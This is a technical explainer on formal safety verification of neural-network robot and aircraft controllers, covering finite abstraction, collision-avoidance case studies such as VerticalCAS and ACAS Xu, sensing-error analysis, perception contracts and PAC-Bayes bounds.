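A good start is one that must reach the goal in time and is not among the states that may reach the obstacle.

The small robot is simple enough to analyze by hand. If we ignore collisions, it is sure to end in the goal if y is above 0 and at most 1.3 at the third choice, because F can move it up to 0.1 m further left and the goal ends at 1.4. The upper limit is 0.1 m lower at each earlier choice: 1.2 at the second and 1.1 at the first. L doesn't lower the limit any further, because the selector chooses L only when y is below 0.6, and L takes the robot no further than 1.2.

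At the second choice, when x is about 1, the robot may enter the forbidden rectangle if it is within about 0.19 m of the line y = 0. Among starts with x = 0, only y = 0 leads there. From every other such start, the robot is at least 0.4 m from the line after one primitive. The small robot therefore has the reach-avoid property from every start with x = 0 and 0 < y ≤ 1.1. If it starts with y between 1.1 and 1.7, the disturbances determine whether it reaches the goal.

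For larger systems, these sets usually have to be approximated. A sound method may err only by overestimating the set of states from which the robot might collide and underestimating the set from which it is certain to arrive.

### Dividing the state space into cells

Finite abstraction replaces the infinitely many states of a robot with a finite number of cells. An algorithm draws an arrow from one cell to another if the robot could move from some state in the first to some state in the second in one step. It then finds the safe cells as follows:

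1. Mark every cell that touches an unsafe state.
2. Mark every cell with an arrow to a marked cell.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new cells.

No arrow leads from an unmarked cell to a marked one, so a robot that starts in an unmarked cell never enters a marked one. The procedure ends because there are finitely many cells. This is consistent with the undecidability result of Schilling and Zimmermann because the procedure may also mark cells from which the robot is safe.

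A primitive library makes the arrows easy to compute. For each cell, a verification tool lists the primitives the selector could choose. The algorithm then draws an arrow from that cell to every cell that the outlet of one of those primitives' funnels could overlap. In step 1, the algorithm also marks the cell if any of those funnels touches an obstacle anywhere along its length.

### Lidar readings as a function of position

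A lidar scanner, which measures distances with laser beams, can give a network hundreds of inputs, far too many to divide into cells. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) divides the robot's positions into cells instead. The robot moves on a flat floor among obstacles with straight edges. The map is known and the scanner always faces the same way, so the robot's position determines every reading.

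Suppose the small robot had a beam pointing straight ahead. From any position in front of the obstacle with y between −0.2 and 0.2, the beam would hit the face at x = 1.5, and the reading would be 1.5 − x. Above y = 0.2, the beam would pass the corner and hit whatever lies behind the obstacle, so the reading would jump. The line y = 0.2 must therefore be a boundary between two regions.

Sun and colleagues find all such boundaries by drawing a line from every corner in the direction opposite to each beam, until the line meets an obstacle or an outer wall. These lines and the edges of the obstacles cut the floor into regions. Within a region, each beam always hits the same edge. If z is the robot's position, the point that the beam hits, measured from the robot, is

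> d = Pz + Q,

where the matrix P and the vector Q are constant throughout the region. This is an affine function, so a solver can treat the scanner as one more linear layer in front of the network.

| Corners | Beams | Regions | Time to compute them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 111 | 0.02 s |
| 8 | 118 | 17,237 | 5.5 s |
| 12 | 120 | 23,347 | 8.1 s |
| 12 | 298 | 142,487 | 86.6 s |

If the robot's state includes variables other than position, such as speed, the algorithm divides those into equal intervals too. It starts with an arrow from every cell to every other, and deletes an arrow only after a solver proves that the robot can't make that move. An arrow left in by mistake makes the result more conservative but not unsound.

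Checking the arrows takes much longer than drawing the regions. To check an arrow, one program picks a combination of active ReLUs, and another checks whether any position is consistent with it. If none is, the second program returns a small set of conflicting conditions, which rules out many other combinations. Sun and colleagues collect these conflicts for each region in advance. For a network with 32 neurons, only 11 of the 4.3 billion combinations were possible in one region. With this preparation, checking one arrow for a network of 82 neurons in a single hidden layer took 0.5 seconds instead of 50.

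The preparation becomes slow for deep networks. With 102 neurons, it took 43 seconds for one hidden layer and 293 seconds for two. With three layers and only 62 neurons, it took three and a half hours. These times are for a single region. Because 142,487 regions form about 20 billion pairs, the algorithm tests groups of regions together where it can. Sun and colleagues timed the stages separately and did not report the time for a complete proof.

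The method assumes linear motion and exact lidar readings, and it checks for collisions only at the end of each time step. It proves that the robot avoids collisions, but not that it reaches its goal. The network outputs continuous commands, but the method would also work for a network that chooses among motion primitives, because once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the condition "primitive i has the highest score" is a list of linear inequalities.

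### Every encounter on a grid

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used cells to analyse two controllers that choose from a list, VerticalCAS and a similar system for turns, HorizontalCAS, which chooses among five instructions. For each cell, they used a verification tool to list the instructions the networks could issue, and the equations of motion to find the cells the aircraft could be in one second later.

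| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Network queries | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Computing time for the queries | 5.5 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |

Julian and Kochenderfer then followed the arrows forward from every cell where an encounter can begin, adding new intruders at the edge of the sensor range at each step. Eventually the set of reachable cells stopped changing. It contained no collisions, so both systems are safe indefinitely under the assumed motion.

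Those assumptions are narrow. For VerticalCAS, the proof still worked when the aircraft's accelerations differed from the expected ones by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. For HorizontalCAS, it failed when the turn rates could vary even slightly. With networks retrained to warn earlier, the proof worked for variations of 0.2° per second, but those networks gave more warnings.

The analysis also found a fault in how successive choices interact. If the pilot responded up to three seconds late, VerticalCAS could keep switching between "climb" and "descend", because the aircraft, still following an old instruction, had meanwhile passed the intruder's altitude. Adding a rule against reversing more than once made the proof work again.

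Julian and Kochenderfer also examined how late HorizontalCAS can begin to act. They proved it safe from every starting state in which the aircraft would stay at least 2,000 feet apart for 24 seconds if the drone flew straight. The proof failed when they shortened the 24 seconds to 20.

The number of cells is the main obstacle to this approach. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), current algorithms either build a small graph slowly or a large one quickly. It recommends looking instead for a function that proves the property without a graph, as V does for a funnel.

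### Searching backwards from collisions

Most states in a large grid may be unable to lead to a collision. A backward search from the collisions examines only the states that could, but it must determine which states make the network choose a given command. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) states that no scalable algorithm solves this problem directly. Its method encloses the predecessor states in a box by finding the smallest and largest possible value of each state variable. To prove that the system reaches a target, it then looks for the largest part of the box whose forward over-approximation stays inside that target. Akinwande and colleagues developed three algorithms for this second step, which trade precision against speed, and combined the backward sets with forward ones.

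Bak and Tran avoid the problem with state quantization, which rounds the state to the centre of its cell before the network runs. All states in a cell then produce the same command, and running the network once reveals which one. The size and design of the network no longer matter. For ACAS Xu, the search works as follows:

1. Divide the collision states into small sets by position, speed, heading and last command. The coarsest division had 1,267,200 sets.
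2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. This can be exact, because for a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear and reversible.
3. Keep only the cells in which the network issues the command that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no predecessors remain or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

If no collision set leads back to the beginning of an encounter, the system with rounding is safe. If one does, Bak and Tran replay that encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay does not end in a collision, they make the cells smaller and search again. They proved that this process eventually yields either a proof that the system with rounding is safe or a collision in the original system.

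A proof for the system with rounding does not apply to the system without it. Suppose we divide the small robot's readings into cells 0.2 m wide, one of which runs from 0 up to 0.2. The selector then treats a reading of exactly 0 as 0.1 and chooses L. With rounding, the robot avoids the obstacle from every start at x = 0, but without rounding it can hit the obstacle from y = 0. The proof applies to the robot only if engineers build the rounding into it. Bak and Tran suggest this for certified aircraft and expect it to reduce performance only slightly.

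In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, a fast intruder approached a slow drone. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get away. They therefore tried to prove safety for fast drones only. They proved that the system with rounding is safe for drone speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964. In 150 million random simulations of the same type of encounter, no drone flying faster than 343 feet per second collided.

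The successful proof checks for collisions only once per second, so it doesn't exclude a collision between two checks. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second. This gap doesn't affect the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

Bak and Tran also checked their networks at the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used. This took 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two CPU-hours. The HorizontalCAS analysis took 227 CPU-hours, even though its networks are smaller, but it covers them without rounding.

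Engineers can also combine a table with a network. For the same family of systems, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a controller that first checks whether the current state lies in one of a set of stored boxes. If it does, the controller returns the command stored for that box. Otherwise, it runs the network.

### From possible to probable collisions

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) replaces the worst-case verdict on each cell with an upper limit on the collision probability. It treats the cells as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state.

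Let A(c) be the set of actions the network could choose somewhere in cell c. Each action a has a few possible outcomes, where outcome i has probability p_i and can lead to any cell in a set C_i(a). The limit P(c) is 1 for a cell that contains a collision state. For every other cell,

> P(c) = the largest value, over all a in A(c), of Σ p_i × (the largest P(c′) over all c′ in C_i(a)).

Suppose an action has a 90 per cent chance of leading to cells with limits of 0 and 0.02, and a 10 per cent chance of leading to cells with limits of 0.1 and 0.5. The limit for that action is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068. If the network could also choose an action with a limit of 0.2 in the same cell, the limit for the whole cell is 0.2. The calculation starts with P = 0 for all cells without a collision and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing.

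The formula pessimistically assumes that the network always picks the worst action on the list and that each outcome leads to the worst cell it could reach. Smaller cells make both assumptions less pessimistic. Katz and colleagues first split cells in which the network could choose more than one action. Before calling the verification tool, they run the network at the corners of each cell and split the cell immediately if the actions differ. Their method took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid.

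They then split cells during the probability calculation. The table gives results for a simplified version of VerticalCAS in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. The last column shows the largest collision probability from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally.

| Cells split according to | Number of cells | Time | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
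| Possible actions and uncertainty about the next cell | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Both of these, and differences in risk between actions | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Splitting only along the network's decision boundaries gave a useless limit of 1. Most of the improvement came from following the motion more precisely.

For the full system, the collision probability is at most 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight, and at most 0.0605 from any start. In the worst case, both aircraft start in a fast descent, with the intruder about 660 feet below. Simulations gave similar but lower probabilities, which suggests that these upper bounds are fairly tight. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

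The model behind these numbers assumes that pilots respond one second late and, after an instruction to climb or descend, accelerate in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time. A worst-case analysis that allowed these responses would have to consider a pilot who does the wrong thing every second. The model instead draws each second's response independently, given the last instruction, so the limit does not cover a real pilot who misunderstands an instruction and may keep making the same mistake.

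### Decision trees and the rate of choice

Engineers can make each choice easier to analyze by replacing the network with a decision tree during verification. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that converts a ReLU network that picks the highest-scoring action into a decision tree that picks the same action for every input. The algorithm splits the inputs by the state of each ReLU, as branch and bound can, and then splits each part further until one action scores highest throughout it. For the small robot, the result is equivalent to comparing the reading with −0.6, 0 and 0.6, without the four hidden units.

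For a fixed number of inputs, layers and actions, the tree's size grows only polynomially with the network's width, but the exponent depends on the number of inputs and layers. The method therefore suits selectors with few inputs.

Chang and colleagues tested it on two standard control problems. It made verification up to 21 times faster for a weak car that has to rock its way up a hill, and up to twice as fast for a pole balanced on a cart. But when the solver checked the car's whole run in one query, it took more than 60,000 seconds for runs of more than 38 choices with a tiny network, or more than 64 with the equivalent tree. For the pole, it could not handle more than 10 choices with either.

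Frequent decisions also make a proof harder, as with the competition's cart and pole. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured this effect for a network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. They divided its sideways position and heading into 128 × 128 cells and calculated from what share of them the aircraft stays on the runway:

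| Steering commands per second | Share of cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

More frequent commands normally improve control, but they make this analysis less precise, because each step extends the reachable set to the edges of whole cells. At 100 commands per second, the aircraft travels only 5 cm between commands, and these small extensions soon add up to more than its actual movement.

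ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also analysed steering that changes continuously. They replaced the network in each cell with a linear rule plus an error margin, and verified 84 per cent of the cells. This is not yet a proof, because it depends on the network staying within those margins. The verification tools could not determine whether it does in about 80 per cent of the cells, and found that it does not in a few others.

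### When a counterexample is not real

An abstract counterexample is a chain of cells leading to a collision. It is spurious if no real run follows it. For example, suppose one of the small robot's cells contains the lateral positions from 0.1 up to 0.6. From every start in this cell, the selector chooses L, which takes the robot to between 0.5 and 1.2. Part of this range lies in the same lateral cell at the second choice. The abstraction marks that cell as unsafe because a robot at x = 1 and y = 0.1 may hit the obstacle. It therefore also marks the starting cell as unsafe, even though that cell contains the whole strip from 0.2 to 0.45 that we have already proved safe.

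The robot enters the second cell only at its upper end, at 0.5 or above, but the counterexample continues from the lower end. This can happen because the graph records which cells are connected, but not which states inside them are. Splitting the cell at 0.3 removes the spurious counterexample, since every position from 0.3 up is safe at the second choice. A counterexample can also be spurious because it uses a primitive that the selector would choose only in another part of the cell, or because the set that bounds the motion is too large.

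The three main methods differ in what they prove and in what a failed proof means:

| | Finite abstraction | Backward search with rounding | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | No collision from unmarked cells, for unlimited time | No collision at the checked moments, for the controller with rounding | An upper limit on the collision probability from each cell |
| Extra assumption | Bounded disturbances | Motion that can be calculated backwards exactly | A known probability for each disturbance |
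| Meaning of a failure | A collision may or may not be possible | Replaying the encounter can confirm a real collision | A high limit may reflect real danger or large cells |

All three become impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 100 intervals per variable, three variables give a million cells, six give a trillion, and the 12 variables of a quadrotor give 10^24. A primitive library can reduce the number of cells. If any funnel can follow any other, as in Majumdar and Tedrake's quadrotor library, speed and tilt always lie within the next funnel's inlet. The cells then need to cover only position and compass direction, provided the selector's readings depend on nothing else.

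## How does sensing error change the proof?

The analysis so far assumes that the selector receives exact readings. Real readings contain small errors, which a proof has to treat differently from wind or wheel slip.

Suppose the small robot is at y = 0.6 when it makes its second choice. If slip pushes it 1 cm off course during the next primitive, its final position is off by 1 cm. If the sensor reads 1 cm too low, the selector receives 0.59 and chooses L instead of F, and the robot ends half a metre further left. Actuation error widens the set of states the robot can be in, while sensing error also widens the set of primitives it may execute from a given state, and one extra primitive can shift the robot by a whole step. Slip can carry the robot across a threshold too, but the selector then bases its choice on the robot's true position.

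While a primitive is running, sensing error behaves much more like slip. Take the correcting controller from the discussion of funnels, which steers back at k metres per second for each metre of deviation. If it measures the deviation with an error of up to ν, the worst error adds kν to the sideways push, and the funnel condition becomes

> dr/dt > 0.1 + kν − kr.

With k = 1 and ν = 0.05, a funnel with a constant half-width of 0.16 m is enough, compared with 0.11 m for an exact sensor. The funnel widens in proportion to the error. The half-metre jumps occur only when the selector chooses a primitive.

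### Enlarging the set of readings

Let e be the largest possible sensing error. At each choice, the analysis takes three steps:

1. Enlarge the set of true states by e in every direction, which gives all the readings the selector might receive.
2. List every primitive that the selector could choose for some reading in the enlarged set.
3. For each listed primitive, find the true states from which a reading within e could trigger it, and apply the primitive's funnel to those states.

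The induction that proved the forward algorithm sound still works, because in every real run the true state is in one of the sets and the primitive the controller actually chooses is on the list.

Step 3 starts from true states because a wrong reading does not change the robot's position. If the robot is at 0.55 and the sensor reads 0.60, the selector chooses F, which can take the robot down to 0.45. A calculation that applied F to the reading would give a lower limit of 0.50 and exclude this run, so it would be unsound.

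Sensing error also makes splitting less effective. With an exact sensor, a cut at y = 0.6 separates the states that lead to L from those that lead to F. Once the sensor has error, both primitives are possible from every y between 0.6 − e and 0.6 + e. Finer splitting cannot remove this band, because the robot can choose either primitive from each state in it.

### The small robot with an imperfect sensor

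With e = 0.05 m, the calculation runs as follows:

| Choice | True y | Readings | Primitive | True y that allows it | y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.5 | L | 0.2 to 0.45 | 0.6 to 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 1.05 | 0.55 to 1.1 | L | 0.6 to 0.65 | 1.0 to 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 1.05 | 0.55 to 1.1 | F | 0.6 to 1.05 | 0.5 to 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.45 to 1.3 | L | 0.5 to 0.65 | 0.9 to 1.25 |
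| 3 | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.45 to 1.3 | F | 0.55 to 1.25 | 0.45 to 1.35 |

With sensing error, y ends between 0.45 and 1.35, compared with 0.5 to 1.25 for an exact sensor. This range is still inside the goal, which runs from 0.4 to 1.4, and y never falls below 0.45 while the robot passes the obstacle, so the reach-avoid property holds.

Any sensing error, however small, adds a third possible sequence, L-L-F. A robot at exactly 0.6 chooses L if its reading falls even slightly short, and two further pushes to the left can then take it to 1.3. The upper limit therefore jumps from 1.25 to 1.3 as soon as there is any error, then grows smoothly as the error increases.

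For sensing errors e up to 0.1 m, the same steps give a final y between 0.5 − e and 1.3 + e. At e = 0.1, this range just fits inside the goal. Above 0.1, the robot can miss. With e = 0.12, for example, a robot at 0.71 may get a reading of 0.59 and choose L. If the disturbances push it left by 0.1 m during L and again during F, it ends at 1.41.

The proof of collision avoidance still holds for somewhat larger errors, as long as e is below 0.2. Every reading is then positive, so the selector never chooses R. It chooses F only if the true y is at least 0.6 − e, and F lowers y by at most 0.1, so y stays at or above 0.5 − e. This is more than 0.3, the top of the forbidden rectangle. L only moves the robot further from the rectangle.

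At e = 0.2 this argument fails, and a collision is possible. If the robot starts at y = 0.2 and the sensor always reads 0.2 too low, the reading is 0, all scores tie, and the selector chooses F. It chooses F again at the second choice, and the robot drives into the corner of the obstacle.

At e = 0.25 the selector can also turn the wrong way:

1. The robot starts at y = 0.2, the sensor reads −0.05, and the selector chooses R.
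2. R would take the robot to −0.3, but a disturbance pushes it 0.1 m left, to −0.2.
3. The sensor now reads 0.05, and the selector chooses L.
4. After 0.4 seconds of L, the robot's centre is at (1.4, 0), and the robot touches the front of the obstacle.

Either primitive alone would have been harmless here. R had moved the robot to a position from which repeating R, the correct choice for y = −0.2, would have taken it past the obstacle.

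Julian and Kochenderfer added sensing error to their analysis of HorizontalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that chooses among five turn instructions. They enlarged each cell by 5 per cent of the distance to the other aircraft before listing the possible instructions. The network queries took about a hundred times longer, and the proof failed. In many cells, both "strong left" and "strong right" became possible whatever the previous instruction was, so the analysis could not rule out an aircraft repeatedly reversing its turn until it collided. This does not show that a real aircraft would do so. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily in training or preventing repeated reversals in flight.

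### Letting the worst error be an opponent

Sets of boxes become loose after several steps, especially when the list of possible commands is long. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compute a value V(x, t) for every state x and time t instead of propagating boxes. V(x, t) is the robot's smallest clearance from the unsafe region between t and the end of the run if all errors and disturbances are as bad as possible. If it is positive, a robot in state x at time t stays safe until the end of the run.

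Let l(x) be the clearance at x, with zero or negative values in the unsafe region. At the final time, V equals l. The calculation then works backwards in short steps of length Δ:

> V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V(x′, t + Δ),

where x′ ranges over all states that some allowed disturbance and sensing error could produce from x. As Δ shrinks to zero, this rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which software solves on a grid of states.

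Hamilton-Jacobi analysis normally finds the best possible control and assumes the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues keep the controller fixed. They combine the estimator, the controller and the robot into one system whose only free inputs are disturbances and sensing errors, so the standard equation applies. For a simple controller, they can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network, they use α,β-CROWN to bound the commands that any error could cause, then use the worst command within those bounds, which is sound but conservative. For a selector, the list of primitives from step 2 would replace the bounds.

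Their first test was an aircraft taxiing along a runway. It steered using a neural network's estimates of its sideways position and heading, which were based on camera images. If the aircraft started on the centreline, it was provably safe for 20 seconds as long as the estimation errors stayed within bounds that covered 99.68 per cent of the errors on the test images. With bounds that covered 99.7 per cent, the aircraft could leave the runway under the original steering rule, but it remained safe with other settings found in the analysis.

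The 99.68 per cent coverage applies to each error separately, not to a whole run. If a run used 20 images with independent errors, all 20 errors would fall within the bounds in only about 94 per cent of runs.

The other test simulated a lunar rover that estimates its movement from camera images in the dark. The error bound grew by 0.1 m in each direction and 0.02 radians in heading every second, and switching on the headlights reset it to zero. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover could safely drive without lights from each state, and used the result to decide when to switch them on. Random testing, with 10,000 runs from each state on the grid, missed many unsafe starting states that the calculation had found for the same controller, because random errors are rarely all in the worst direction.

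On a simplified rover task with one obstacle, NNV, a tool that propagates sets, found an unsafe region of starting states 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one Lin and colleagues calculated, and the ratio grew with the length of the run. Their calculation took about half a minute on a graphics processor, while NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. The drawback of their method is its grid, which already needed 100 million points in the main rover test to cover three state variables and time. A finite grid also solves the equation only approximately, so a strict proof would have to include the numerical error.

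### Noise without a firm bound

If sensing errors are Gaussian, no finite bound e covers all of them, but a proof can still use a worst-case result by calculating how often the errors exceed its bound. The small robot is safe for e = 0.1 m and takes three readings. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 m, the chance that any of the three exceeds 0.1 m is at most 1.7 in a million, so the robot has the reach-avoid property with probability at least 0.9999983. With a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the upper bound on the chance of failure rises to 14 per cent.

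In *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) calculate directly with Gaussian noise, but they add it to the robot's motion and assume exact lidar readings. They divide the floor into cells, as in the lidar method of Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, and use a solver to find an upper bound on the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. To test a bound q, the solver searches for a position in the first cell from which the probability of reaching the second could be at least q. If none exists, q is a valid bound, and the algorithm tries a lower one.

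To bound the collision risk one step earlier, the method multiplies each destination cell's risk by the upper limit on the probability of reaching it, then adds the results. But the limits for different destinations can come from different positions in the starting cell, so they may add up to more than 1. Suppose a robot can reach two cells with probability at most 0.8 each, and their risks are 0.5 and 0.4. The sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.72. The true probabilities total at most 1, so the worst case is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. The method makes this correction, and also merges destination cells that are too far apart for any one position to have a good chance of reaching both.

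Each limit is an upper bound on the probability that the robot is in an unsafe position at one step, so covering a whole run requires adding the limits for all its steps. In a simulation of a point-sized robot with a 32-neuron network, the limits were always higher than the collision frequency in about 10,000 runs, but the gap widened with the number of steps. The same approach could handle noisy readings if a solver could bound the probability of each choice. The solver would have to account for how the network turns a bell-shaped sensing error into a probability for each primitive.

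The distribution of a sensor's errors is usually unknown, but conformal prediction needs only sample runs from it. Suppose engineers record the largest error in each of 99 runs and sort these values from smallest to largest. The largest error in a new run is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among them, so it has a 95 per cent probability of being no larger than the 95th value. The new run must come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, but the errors within a run need not be independent.

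*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses such bounds as the sensing error in a reachability analysis. It divides the state space into regions with separate bounds, because a sensor may be much less accurate in some places than in others. If the regions' permitted failure probabilities add up to 5 per cent, all the bounds together hold for a whole run with 95 per cent probability.

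One of their test cases is close to choosing among motion primitives. A simulated racing car, a tenth of full size, uses lidar to drive round a corner. Ten times a second, its controller steers either fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimated deviation from a reference path. Whenever the possible estimates include zero, the analysis has to follow both choices. It merges similar branches once their number exceeds a limit:

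| Most branches kept per step | Proved distance from the walls | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.0 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 19.9 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 21.0 cm | 109 hours |
| 500 | 21.0 cm | 336 hours |

The car comes closest to the walls just after the corner, when relatively few branches have formed, so keeping more than 100 of them does not help. These times are for five seconds of driving. Most of the branching came from the steering choice rather than the boundaries between regions.

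Separate bounds for each region increased the car's proved distance by only about 1 cm compared with bounds that varied over time. They helped more in a test with a car that climbs a hill using blurred camera images. There they made the reachable sets 21 per cent smaller, but the analysis took about five times as long. Both sets of bounds apply only to runs of the controller that produced the samples. A new selector needs new sample runs because it may take the robot to places where the sensor is less accurate.

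### Why cameras are harder

Enlarging a position reading by e to account for sensing error gives a short interval. An image contains hundreds or millions of numbers, and bounding each pixel separately does not describe how real camera images vary. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel. Bounds wide enough to include this change would also include many images that no camera could take, and a network could choose almost any primitive for some of them.

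A proof needs the set of images possible from each state, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that no established mathematical method describes this set for the real world. The map-based lidar method avoids the problem because the robot's position determines every reading.

Katz and colleagues analysed a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway using camera images. They replaced the camera with a second neural network, which takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and two numbers for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible, and generates an 8 × 16 pixel image. Joining it to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which ordinary verification tools can analyse. Using 16,384 cells, they proved that an aircraft starting on the runway and pointing within 10° of its direction settles near the centreline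 within 16 seconds.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. One version of the generator drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes, so a proof using it would have ignored every image that showed a dash. Katz and colleagues detected such omissions by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could make, and they used a better version for the proof. This test cannot show that the generator covers images outside the training set, which contained 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. The proof also excluded the outer part of the generator's range, where it often drew unrealistic images.

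Larger images make the calculation harder. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) combines the image generator, the controller and the equations of motion over several steps into one network. On an emergency braking system whose generator had 24 times as many image outputs, the earlier method could not prove any state safe, but the combined network made a useful analysis possible.

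Estornell and colleagues describe a scene as separate objects that rotate and shift with the robot's state, instead of using a learned generator, and calculate linear bounds on every pixel from those movements. For a two-part arm, for example, the angle of the upper part determines both how that part looks and where the lower part is. The resulting reachable sets are true over-approximations if this description of the scene is correct, as it is for the simple computer-drawn scenes in their tests, such as a pole balanced on a cart. A real street also has shadows, reflections and unfamiliar objects, which no short list of movements describes.

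### Contracts for perception

A perception contract bounds what a perception system reports without describing the images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a rule M that assigns a set of estimates to each true state x, with two requirements:

- Conformance: from every state x and in every allowed environment, the system's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the robot is safe if its controller may receive any estimate in M(x).

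The real robot is safe if the rule meets the correctness requirement and the sensor conforms to the rule. For the small robot, the calculation for e = 0.1 shows that the rule assigning the interval from y − 0.1 to y + 0.1 meets the correctness requirement. Engineers can check separately, without the selector, whether a particular sensor conforms to the rule.

Li and colleagues learn the contract from samples. They fit a function to the average estimate from each state, and then a radius that contains a chosen share of the estimates. If n independent samples show a conformance of p̂, the true conformance is at least

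> p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability 1 − δ. To make the subtracted term 0.01 with δ = 0.001 takes about 34,500 samples. When reachability analysis shows that the robot might leave its required region, the algorithm divides the starting states, removes difficult environments and learns a new contract.

They tested this on a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A network finds marked points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and direction. The algorithm found a range of lighting conditions in which every landing would be safe if the contract held. It excluded some normal daylight conditions in which sun glare made the runway too bright. Of 10 simulated landings under excluded conditions, 8 left the required region, while all 30 under accepted conditions stayed inside it.

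However, the contract's measured conformance was 92.4 per cent, and the safety theorem requires 100. In the 30 successful landings, 98.6 per cent of the estimates conformed, which still leaves about 14 violations per landing. One landing left the computed reachable set but stayed within the required region. For a drone flying through gates, Li and colleagues accepted a contract with 72.4 per cent conformance. All 20 simulated flights were safe, but these tests do not prove that the drone will always be safe. A brief error may do little harm to a controller that steers continuously, but it could cause a selector to commit the robot to the wrong primitive for a second or more.

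In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use a contract in reverse while the vehicle is moving. Their program works out which true states could have produced the current estimate and gives the controller the most dangerous one. If a car's camera-based estimate puts the vehicle ahead at 30 m but the true distance could be as little as 22 m, the controller acts on 22 m. In simulated driving in different weather, this prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios that were unsafe without it, and journeys took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. They link the other 12 to failures of conformance, in which the set of states learned from data did not contain the true one.

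## What can be guaranteed in environments the robot has never seen?

The proof for the small robot assumes the obstacle is in a known place. If someone moved it half a metre to the left, a robot starting at y = 0.2 would drive straight into it, because the selector uses only the robot's lateral position and would make the same choices as before. A robot that works in many buildings needs a selector that senses obstacles, and nobody can repeat the proof for every arrangement of furniture. Engineers can instead run the selector in a sample of environments and calculate how badly it could do, on average, in new ones.

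Here, an environment is everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as obstacles or other cars. As before, we assume that environments are independent draws from one unknown distribution.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Machine learning researchers developed PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to bound how often a trained classifier will be wrong on new data. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) applies it to robots by treating each environment as one data point. The robot's whole run in an environment gets a single score between 0 and 1, where 0 is complete success, so the theory works even though each choice changes what the robot senses next.

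PAC-Bayes theory describes a probability distribution over networks instead of one network, and the robot draws a network from this distribution before it starts. Engineers fix a prior distribution without looking at the N environments in the sample, then choose a posterior distribution that gives more weight to networks that did well in those environments.

Let C be the average cost in the sample for networks drawn from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, their average cost in new environments is at most

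> (√(C + R) + √R)², where R = (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior differs from the prior. For a finite set of networks, it is the sum of p ln(p/p₀) over all of them, where p is a network's posterior probability and p₀ its prior probability. The bound includes KL because a posterior that closely fits the sample may perform well on it partly by luck. The bound holds for every posterior at once, so engineers can search for the posterior that minimizes it.

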